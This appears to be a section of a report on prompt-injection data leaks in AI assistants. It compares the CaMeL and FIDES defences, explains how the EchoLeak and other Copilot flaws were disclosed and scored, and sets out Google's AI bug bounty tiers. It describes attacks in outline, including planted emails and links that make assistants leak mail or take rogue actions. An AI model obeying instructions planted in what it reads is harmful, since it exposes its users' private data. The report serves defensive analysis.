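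CaMeL assumes that the request came from the user. It would probably not have stopped SearchLeak or CoSnitch, where a link supplied the request, because the planning model would have planned the theft as an ordinary task. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to think about them. CaMeL's designers write that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

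### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

In most published tests, CaMeL stops nearly every attack, but assistants that use it finish fewer tasks. Reported completion rates on AgentDojo vary widely. Tallam and Miller give 67%, while *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports 30% for an adapted version of CaMeL. That version blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

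How well CaMeL works probably depends on how developers set it up. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison with and without CaMeL, tested five models in systems where one agent passes parts of a job to others. One of CaMeL's designers is a co-author. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successful attacks involved handovers between agents, and an extension that preserves the record of where data came from across handovers reduced the rate to zero.

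Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. On these figures, a company using a current model would give up about 13 points of usefulness to stop attacks that almost always fail without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that in large tests, adaptive attackers have breached every leading model they tried. The case for CaMeL therefore rests on its protection against future attacks, which no benchmark can measure.

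The full loss may also be greater than 13 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on the data, so they measured the loss from separating the two models but not from the checks that would have stopped the false address for Bob.

CaMeL is harder to apply to an assistant that operates a computer through its screen, because the assistant normally checks the screen before every click and CaMeL's planning model isn't allowed to see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for everything likely to appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Outsiders could not add new actions to the plan, but a deceptive page could still lead the assistant down the wrong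 branch. Policies help less here because the same action, a click, might close a banner or delete a file.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents that work by typing commands. Neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent, another system that limits an agent's privileges, clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by about two-thirds or more on three of the four models measured. The finding applies only to the adaptations tested. One plausible reason for it is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a check on each tool can do little to separate harmful actions from legitimate ones.

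### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft researchers designed FIDES, which also uses a quarantined model but plans one step at a time (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the assistant derives something from several sources, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it.

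Before a tool runs, the software checks these labels against two main rules. An action with consequences must come from a trusted decision, and data may go only to people entitled to read it. For tools that send data out, a developer can require both rules to be met or accept either one. If either is enough, the employee can send Dana a summary of emails she never received, because the employee's choice to send it meets the first rule.

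Microsoft gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't entitled to them. Once the assistant has read both, the label showing who may read anything it writes is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex.

Labels can therefore prevent some leaks that come from poor judgement. They wouldn't help much in the dentist example, because "I'm busy on Thursday" and "I have divorce mediation on Thursday" come from the same calendar entry and have the same label.

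FIDES can also handle some requests that depend on what an email contains. For example, a user might ask the assistant to create an event if any of three emails proposes a meeting. The planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the emails. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planning model act on the answer. The quarantined model then fills in the date and participants. Alternatively, the planning model can open the emails itself, but from then on the software treats the session as untrusted and restricts its actions.

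Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, although AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES that the researchers rejected after inspecting them. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

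| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average falls from 84% for the unprotected assistant to 50% for FIDES. The loss is smallest in the office setting, which is closest to Microsoft 365 Copilot. A stronger model, o1, used FIDES better and reached 68% on the travel tasks.

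Meta's rule is much easier to adopt than FIDES because a product team can apply it at the design stage, without software that tracks every piece of data. But the rule applies to a whole session, so an assistant that reads outside mail, holds private files and can send messages needs supervision. FIDES checks each action separately and can let many of the assistant's actions go ahead.

### Whether a safe assistant is still useful

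People want assistants partly for requests they haven't thought through, and these designs handle such requests worst. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper's patterns restrict agents and "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", which the researchers consider a valuable trade-off.

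The separation prevents the assistant from carrying out requests like "deal with Dana's email", which require it to follow instructions in outside text. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed likewise required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. The labels don't distinguish a real bill from a forged one, because both are outside requests for payment.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also designed FIDES, reply that the usual comparison is unfair because the protected assistant must work without human approval, while the unprotected one's score ignores the approvals a cautious product would require. When they counted those approvals, an ordinary assistant using o3-mini needed about 48 across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share. With no approvals allowed, the ordinary assistant completed 24% of tasks and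 FIDES completed 50%. Prudentia, a version that takes the label rules into account when planning, completed 59%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the user approves the email once instead of each action. This is a reasonable way to deal with Dana's email, but that one approval matters a great deal because it also covers any instruction someone has planted in the email.

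The reply is convincing for products that already ask before every important action, because people should read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. It is less convincing for people who let an assistant send mail without asking and have never had a problem, because FIDES would mainly seem to them to make the assistant worse at its job. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that users refuse the harmful requests they are shown, even though the researchers cite confirmation fatigue as a reason to show fewer requests.

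### Designs in use

Microsoft has started putting FIDES into tools for developers. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 20 May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental label checks for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in the command line. GitHub's connector can now label material from public projects as untrusted and material from private ones as private and trusted. The checks in Copilot CLI don't yet cover all tools.

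Most office workers don't use these products, and the protection depends on developers labelling their data correctly. Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who connects a mailbox and forgets the labels gets no protection from them. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat unlabelled data as untrusted by default. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until someone had labelled every tool.

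## How a leak is recorded, scored and fixed as a vulnerability

Few products use designs like FIDES yet, so companies mostly deal with leaks one at a time, after someone reports them. They follow a routine that comes from ordinary software, and parts of it work poorly for online assistants.

### From a private report to a public entry

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the company privately and withholds the details until the company has a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The company's engineers then try to reproduce the leak. This can be harder with a language model than with ordinary software, because the same email may steer the assistant on one attempt and fail on the next. If the engineers succeed, they rate the flaw's severity to help decide how quickly to act, then write and release a fix. The company may publish a CVE entry, and the researcher usually publishes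 a fuller account.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and kept it private until Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April, fixed the flaw in May and published the entry on 11 June, the day Aim Labs went public. The reservation date comes from the copy of the official entry in GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database. On 14 June the American cybersecurity agency CISA added its assessment that nobody was known to have exploited the flaw but that an attacker could automate the attack.

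Microsoft is one of the organisations authorised to issue CVE numbers for their own products, so it decides whether a Copilot flaw gets an entry, writes the description and gives the first score. GCVE counts 4,921 Microsoft entries in 180 days, or about 27 a day.

The descriptions are correspondingly brief. In EchoLeak's, Microsoft says in one sentence that "Ai command injection" let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft used the same sentence for a different Copilot flaw nine months later, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) shows. The title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", also appears on SearchLeak's entry and at least two others from 2026, including one that Microsoft published on 7 May. Readers have to rely on the researchers to learn what data a flaw exposed or how the data got out. If Microsoft's own staff found the flaw,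 there may be no account of either.

### Repairs on the company's own servers

Most of Copilot runs in Microsoft's data centres, so when Microsoft fixes the software there, every customer gets the repaired version with their next request. Flaws in ordinary software can stay open for years after a fix exists because customers put off installing it. Customers have nothing to install for a fix made in the data centres, so an attacker who read about EchoLeak in June 2025 could not find a company that had forgotten to update.

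Outsiders can't check a repair made on a company's own servers. With installed software, researchers can compare the old version with the new one, and users can look up which version they have. The flaw that Lutra Security lists was in Copilot's mobile apps, so its entry lists the version iPhone users need, 2.107.2 or later. EchoLeak's entry has a dash where the version number would go and a tag marking the product as an "exclusively hosted service". After Microsoft changed its servers, no one could test the old version of Copilot.

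A company can also fix flaws on its own servers without telling anyone. For years the CVE catalogue left out most flaws in online services, because its main purpose was to tell customers what to update. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would publish entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action. That was an improvement, but Microsoft made no such promise about less severe flaws, so a user whose assistant had one may never hear of it.

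Security databases still handle these entries awkwardly. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) correctly reports that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers, but then advises readers to update Copilot to the May 2025 version or later, which customers cannot do. GCVE also lists an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model of the chance of someone exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 the estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, higher than for 94% of the flaws in the catalogue. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a year and a half earlier, so the true chance was close to zero.

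Customers can still limit the damage from the next flaw. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* recommended that administrators check their logs for unusual connections and review who has access to what data. Reviewing access is more useful for assistants, since several known leaks never crossed the customer's network.

### Working out EchoLeak's score

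Most entries carry a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. Version 3.1 has three groups of inputs. The base group covers qualities that stay the same over time and for every user. Two optional groups adjust the base score, one for conditions that change over time, such as whether a fix exists, and one for a particular customer's circumstances. The score in headlines is nearly always the base score.

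Companies publish their inputs as a line of abbreviations called a vector. Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak begins with AV:N, for an attack over a network, and AC:L, for low complexity. The table gives all eight inputs, which match GCVE's copy of the official entry. Each input except scope stands for a fixed number.

| Input | Microsoft's choice for EchoLeak | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
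| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: the attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None: the victim doesn't have to do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed: the harm reaches beyond the flawed component | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High: serious loss of secrecy | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low: the attacker can alter something minor | 0.22 |
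| Availability (A) | None: the service keeps working | 0 |

The first four numbers give exploitability, a measure of how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The last three give the impact. The formula first combines them, in such a way that a second kind of harm adds less than it would alone:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because the scope is "changed", the combined figure then goes into the version of the impact formula for harm that spreads:

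7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* adds exploitability to impact and, for a changed scope, multiplies the sum by 1.08. For EchoLeak, the result is about 9.29. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the final score is 9.3 out of 10.

Changing the inputs shows how much each judgement matters. SingCERT's *Security Bulletin 15 July 2026* (2026) lists the standard severity bands: 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical.

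| Change to Microsoft's vector | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | Critical |
| The attack has no effect on integrity | 8.6 | High |
| The victim has to click | 8.2 | High |
| The harm stays within the flawed component | 8.2 | High |
| The attack depends on conditions the attacker can't control | 7.5 | High |
| No effect on integrity, and the harm stays within the component | 7.5 | High |

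Any one of these changes would have lowered EchoLeak's score below the Critical band. The last row is the actual score that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave EchoLeak after its own assessment, and GCVE shows it beside Microsoft's 9.3.

Neither organisation explains its choices in the entry, but both sets are defensible. A flaw in Copilot that exposes mail has spread beyond the flawed component if Copilot and the mailbox it reads are separate systems, but not if they are one Microsoft service. The attack also made Copilot write an answer that its user hadn't asked for, and assessors might disagree about whether that counts as altering something, and so as a loss of integrity.

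Scorers also disagree about what counts as user interaction. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes SearchLeak's disputed 7.5 to NVD judging that the attack needed no user interaction. Even EchoLeak's user interaction rating of "none" is arguable, because the victim had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. CVSS 3.1 has no setting for a victim who only uses the product normally.

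The newer CVSS 4.0, which FIRST published in 2023, does have one, called passive interaction. It also replaces scope with separate ratings, listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, for harm to the flawed system and to other systems. These changes would have made both arguments about EchoLeak easier to settle. But INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still listed EchoLeak's 4.0 score as "pending analysis" in August 2025, and Microsoft continued to use 3.1 for Copilot in 2026.

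### What the formula leaves out

Confidentiality is rated none, low or high. A leak of trivial information would not rate high, but a leak of one employee's medical certificate and a leak of every contract in the company both could. The formula has no input for whether the data concerns health, pay or a divorce, or for whether the people it describes ever used the assistant.

It also has no input for the number of people exposed. A flaw in a program that 50 laboratories use can score the same as one in a product with hundreds of millions of users. CISA separately noted that EchoLeak was automatable, which gives a better indication of how many people could be exposed because an attack that runs by itself can reach many mailboxes, but the only possible values are yes and no.

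CVSS is also poorly suited to attacks that work only some of the time. Rating an attack's complexity as low means an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly, which fits a database flaw much better than a model that follows one planted instruction in a hundred. An assessor could rate the complexity as high instead, which would lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5. But these two settings have to cover both an attack that works 1% of the time and one that works 60% of the time, and even a 1% success rate is serious when the attack is tried on a large scale.

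CVSS measures the severity of a flaw rather than the risk to anyone in particular, and its optional groups only partly fill that gap. A hospital could mark confidentiality as especially important, which would raise EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 10. A company that kept little of value in Microsoft 365 could mark confidentiality as unimportant, which would lower the score to 7.6. But each customer has to make that adjustment itself, and the people whose medical records are in the hospital's mailboxes have no say in it.

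The group for changing circumstances lowers the score instead. Microsoft's full vector for EchoLeak records that nobody had shown working attack code and that an official fix existed, which together reduce the score from 9.3 to 8.1. This reduction is odd for a flaw in an online service, because the fix has already removed the flaw by the time anyone can read the score.

Microsoft also gives each flaw a severity label that doesn't follow the CVSS bands. Faisal reports that it rated the ReLeak flaw in Copilot's code sandbox Critical with a score of 8.6, which CVSS calls High. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw that Microsoft rated Critical, with a score of 7.5. The Hacker News pointed out that SearchLeak was rated Critical at 6.5, which is only Medium under CVSS. Microsoft seems to treat the theft of company data through Copilot as critical even when the CVSS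 score is lower. For a reader who has only the label or the score, the label is probably the better guide.

The sandbox flaw first received a score of 7.4, according to Antipov. Dropping a requirement for user interaction would produce exactly this revision if the vector otherwise matched EchoLeak's but had no effect on integrity. Other combinations give the same two scores, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is correct, the decision about whether an ordinary question to Copilot counts as user interaction changed the score by more than a point.

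### Scores and categories made for AI

Help Net Security's *CVSS 3.1* describes a framework for extending the scoring system, which lets fields such as privacy and health care add their own inputs while keeping the official ones. The published vectors for EchoLeak and the other Copilot flaws discussed here don't use any of these extra inputs.

The best-known attempt to adapt scoring to AI comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, adds a second score for traits that make a flaw in an AI agent more dangerous. Version 0.5, a 2025 draft, lists ten of these traits, including how far the agent acts on its own, what tools it controls, whether it keeps memories and how unpredictable it is. An assessor gives each trait 0, 0.5 or 1, averages the total with the CVSS base score, and multiplies the result by a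 factor that depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

Unlike CVSS, AIVSS accounts for the fact that the same planted email can do more harm in an assistant that sends mail unprompted than in one that only writes summaries. But because it averages the CVSS score with a score for agent traits, the extra danger of an agent can lower the result. If an assessor gave Copilot 6 out of 10 for its agent traits, EchoLeak's 9.3 would become 7.65 before the final factor. The ten traits also describe the assistant and not the data, so a leaked diagnosis gets the same trait score as a leaked lunch order. AIVSS may be useful for deciding which agents deserve the most scrutiny, but as a measure of a privacy leak, it repeats the main omissions of CVSS.

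Entries also list the kind of mistake that caused the flaw, using a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). In November 2024 the catalogue gained CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection in software that builds a model's prompt from outside input without reliably separating that input from the developer's instructions. Another new category, CWE-1426, covers software that fails to check a generative model's output. OWASP keeps its own list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top.

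Microsoft used neither of the new categories for EchoLeak. INCIBE's page from August 2025 lists the flaw under CWE-77, command injection, while Microsoft's current entry, last changed in February 2026, lists it under CWE-74, a broader category for injection of any kind. Both definitions describe software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in outside input, such as the quotation marks that let a visitor's text break out of a database query. EchoLeak's email needed no special elements, because ordinary sentences can steer a language model, and there is no list of dangerous sentences to neutralise.

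The choice of category affects how accurately people can count each type of vulnerability. A researcher who searched the catalogue for CWE-1427 to see how common prompt injection had become would miss EchoLeak, probably the most famous case.

### How long the fixes took

Fixing EchoLeak took from January to May 2025, or between 90 and 150 days depending on the exact dates. Faisal's dates for ReLeak also give only a range for each flaw's repair time, because Cato submitted its three reports over about three weeks.

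| Flaw | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 90 to 150 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | 28 to 50 |
| ReLeak, generated files | 83 to 105 |
| ReLeak, image fetched by Bing | 87 to 109 |

Microsoft was clearly faster with the sandbox. The other two repairs took about three months or more, and their ranges overlap with EchoLeak's, so they are weak evidence that Microsoft has sped up. Researchers commonly give a company 90 days before they publish. Microsoft may have missed that deadline with both the file and image flaws, but the researchers waited anyway. Simonovich published on 3 December, 18 days after the last fix.

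A repair can be slow without being careless. A sandbox should have no connection to the outside, so Microsoft could close that path without removing anything customers used. Copilot's pictures and documents pass through services shared with many other products, which engineers must avoid breaking when they make changes. Even so, Microsoft didn't have to distribute an update or wait for customers to install it, which are common reasons for delay with installed software. During those three months, anyone else who found the same path could have used it, and most customers couldn't have known it existed.

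### When the law requires notice

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the duty to report arises from a personal data breach, not from a flaw alone. The law defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The failure can be accidental, so a breach can happen without an attacker, but someone's data must actually have been affected. Aim Labs' demonstration that EchoLeak could take an employee's mail was therefore not a breach of every Copilot customer's data, though a single real theft by the same method would have been a breach.

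The law puts the main duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For an employee's Microsoft 365 mailbox, that is normally the employer, with Microsoft as a processor that handles the data on the employer's behalf. Microsoft must tell the employer about a breach without undue delay. The employer then has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the people concerned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

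The 72 hours start only when the employer learns of a theft, and thefts through an assistant can be hard to detect. A leak like the one from Copilot's sandbox leaves the employer with no log to examine, so the duty depends heavily on what Microsoft looks for in its own records and tells its customers.

Leaks without an attacker are harder to classify. If Copilot shows an employee a colleague's salary because someone shared a folder too widely, that is probably a breach, since a person with no business reason to see the data has seen it. The fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails for the people who had written them was probably not a breach, unless a summary reached someone else. An assistant that tells a dentist's receptionist about its user's divorce has disclosed personal data, but it is doubtful that any security failed. The GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely private activities,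 but it does apply to the company that runs the assistant for them.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other requirements, including a duty to publish information about flaws once a fix is out, apply from 11 December 2027.

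The Act applies to hardware and software products, and to remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs in order to work. Copilot's Android app is such a product, and the Act probably covers the servers behind it too. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website, although the provider may have to report serious incidents under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services. A company with an app might therefore have to report a server flaw under the Act when a company with only a website would not.

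Neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak appears to have triggered the duty. EchoLeak came before the duty applied. Microsoft fixed all three ReLeak flaws after 11 September, but the Act requires a report only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited a flaw maliciously, and Antipov reports that Cato knew of no real attacks. A company that has found no evidence of exploitation does not have to report a flaw under this rule, even if a researcher has privately shown it that an email from a stranger can leak a mailbox's contents.

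## How Google ranks data leaks against other AI harms

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened in October 2025, pays for reports of flaws, so Google has to decide what each kind of harm is worth to it. Its ranking is probably the most explicit that a large company has made public. Data leaks come second, behind attacks that make an AI product change something in the victim's account.

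Google had paid for reports of flaws in generative AI since 2023, under a program for abuse of its products. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google employees, Parsons and Bennett, as admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" to researchers. The new program covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A flaw that exposes someone's Gmail without involving Gemini belongs to a different program with different rewards.

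### The eight categories

Google labels the categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The definitions below follow TechRadar and SecurityWeek. The amounts are the highest rewards, before any bonus, for flaws in Google's most important products, and come from SecurityWeek and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

| Category | What the attack does | Highest base reward |
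|---|---|---|
| S1, rogue actions | Changes the victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| S2, sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| A1, phishing enablement | Puts lasting web code on a Google-branded site where other users see it, with no warning that a user wrote it, and makes a convincing trap | $5,000 |
| A2, model theft | Extracts a model's complete, confidential parameters | $5,000 |
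| A3, context manipulation | Lastingly manipulates the victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| A4, access control bypass | Extracts data that the attacker should not be able to reach | Under $5,000 |
| A5, unauthorised use | Switches on features on Google's servers without authorisation | Under $5,000 |
| A6, cross-user denial of service | Lastingly stops a product from working for someone else | Under $5,000 |

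The letters probably stand for "security" and "abuse", since Google merged separate reward tables for the two when it set up the program. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports until then, distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature that needs protection against misuse. Leaks caused by planted instructions partly fit both descriptions. Google can close the route by which the data left, but it can't easily remove Gemini's tendency to be misled by an email without also removing its ability to read email. By listing leaks under security, Google accepts that it has something to fix.

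Some of the cases described earlier fit Google's categories. According to OODA Loop, Google's example of a rogue action is a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door. The false memory that Varonis planted in Copilot would have counted as context manipulation if it had been in Gemini.

S2 and A4 are harder to tell apart because both expose data, but they seem to differ mainly in how sensitive the data is. Google makes the same distinction in its general reward rules for ordinary software flaws, and the version from early 2025 includes two examples. A flaw that sends a user's saved address to a third party earns $13,337. A flaw in Google Chat that reveals how many messages someone sent in the past day earns $7,500, reduced from the standard $10,000 for minor impact. The Chat flaw earns less even though Chat is in a higher-paying group of products than the site in the first example.

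On that reasoning, an attack that gets Gemini to reveal the text of an email is an S2 leak, and one that reveals only the number of emails in the mailbox is an A4 bypass. The maximum reward is $15,000 for the first and less than $5,000 for the second. Many cases will be harder to classify. The title of a calendar entry may be routine, such as "budget review", or may reveal a divorce, and how sensitive it is depends partly on who receives it.

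All eight categories describe attacks, so the email that tells a dentist's receptionist about a divorce doesn't clearly fit any of them. Google's general rules set a standard $500 reward for "incidents", which are security problems that are not technical vulnerabilities, such as an employee accidentally making a confidential document public. An assistant's lapse of judgement is somewhat similar to the employee's mistake, but nothing in the AI categories suggests that Google would pay even $500 for it.

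### Why a rogue action can earn more than a leak

Google also divides its AI products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes the coding assistant Jules, the less central Workspace applications, and AI Studio, which developers use to build with Google's models. Most other AI features in Google products fall into the third tier.

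| Highest base reward | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue action | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Sensitive data leak | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

The $10,000 in the third tier probably applies to rogue actions as well as leaks, though SecurityWeek's wording leaves some doubt. Google pays far less for the abuse categories. The lowest reward is $100, for denial of service in a standard product (Miliani, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*).

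Google therefore pays more for a rogue action than for a leak only in its flagship products, possibly because an assistant in those products can do more damage. Gemini can delete calendar events and control home devices, while a hijacked tool for testing prompts can affect fewer things. The harm from a leaked document depends much less on which product leaked it, which would explain why Google pays the same for leaks in the first two tiers.

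The gap is also new. The earlier abuse rules normally capped rewards at $13,337 for reports of both actions and leaks. The 2025 program raised the maximum by half for rogue actions in flagship products but by only about 12% for leaks.

Google's decision to rank rogue actions above data leaks seems defensible for typical cases. A rogue action can put someone in physical danger, as the unlocked door does, or change a setting that lets the attacker return. But a victim can often undo an action, for example by restoring a deleted meeting, and can't make a stranger forget a leaked diagnosis. Leaks can also lead to actions, as when the stolen mail includes a password-reset link. Many leaks must therefore be worse for the victim than a rogue action.

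The two categories also overlap. In the attack that Miggo found, Gemini created a calendar event that both changed the victim's data and exposed private meetings. SecurityWeek reports that a single panel now reviews all AI reports and pays the highest reward available across the security and abuse tables. If the panel accepted the new event as a change with a clear security impact, a report like Miggo's could qualify for $20,000.

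Many leaks depend on an action of this kind, such as sending an email or saving a file. A leak through the address of an image changes nothing in the victim's account, so its maximum reward would stay at $15,000. Two attacks that took the same emails could earn different amounts because of how the emails got out.

### Working out one reward

Miliani quotes Google as saying that bonuses for a report's quality and novelty could raise a reward to as much as $30,000, 1.5 times the highest base reward of $20,000.

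Suppose a researcher shows that a stranger's email can make Gemini send out a user's private mail. Gmail is a flagship product, so the base reward is up to $15,000. If the full bonus applies to leaks in the same way, the most the researcher can earn is:

$15,000 × 1.5 = $22,500

An outstanding report of a leak can therefore earn more than an ordinary report of a rogue action. A report of the same leak in a third-tier product would earn at most $10,000 × 1.5 = $15,000.

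Under Google's general rules from early 2025, an exceptional report had to analyse the root cause and propose a patch or an effective mitigation. Weak reports earned half the normal amount, which would be $7,500 for the Gmail leak if the AI program did the same. Root-cause analysis is awkward for planted instructions because the deepest cause is already well known and has no patch. A researcher can more usefully identify how the data got out and suggest how to close that route.

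The panel could also pay less. The earlier abuse rules mention lower rewards for attacks that require "unusual user interaction". Asking Gemini about the day's meetings is hardly unusual, so the reward for an attack triggered by that question should be reduced little, if at all. Considering how unusual the interaction is makes more sense than the all-or-nothing test in CVSS 3.1.

### The confusion over prompt injection

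SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine and Miliani reported that the program excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Taken literally, the exclusion of prompt injection would rule out Google's own example of a qualifying leak, in which an injected prompt sends an attacker a summary of someone's email.

The German news site heise online described the scope more accurately. It reported that Google's list of qualifying flaws includes prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the state of the victim's account. The exclusion covers what Google calls content-related issues. An injection that makes Gemini leak the user's mail still qualifies, but if it only makes Gemini give a silly or offensive answer, Google wants the user to report it through the product's feedback function.

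The earlier abuse rules already made this distinction. They accepted invisible injections that changed a victim's account and rejected jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. They had no separate entry for injections that leaked a victim's private data, though a report of one could still qualify as a valid security or abuse issue. The 2025 program gave these leaks their own category and ranked it near the top. This invited reports of leaks more clearly than before, although the press described the change as an exclusion. That misreading could do some harm if it led a researcher to report a serious leak through the feedback function or not at all.

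*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from Google's bug bounty program. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact on anyone else is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, in which case Google could never fix them all.

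Only the first of these reasons clearly separates jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection. Two researchers can write completely different emails that mislead Gemini in the same way, and the supply of such emails may also be endless. But leaks are easier for the panel to count. If two emails send data out through the same image feature, the panel can treat them as one flaw and pay once for closing that route.

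Leaks, like jailbreaks, can also be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox write that when Google's staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the problem "just happens about once every hundred times". They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a leak. A researcher may therefore struggle to get paid for a flaw that is still dangerous on a large scale.

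Brown and Jaycox said Google planned to offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks. With grants, Google does not have to decide whether each new jailbreak is a separate flaw.

### What Google has paid

In the first year of rewards for generative AI, Google received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, according to Brown and Jaycox. About one report in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to make changes, a rate similar to that of Google's other programs. The payments averaged about $360 per report received.

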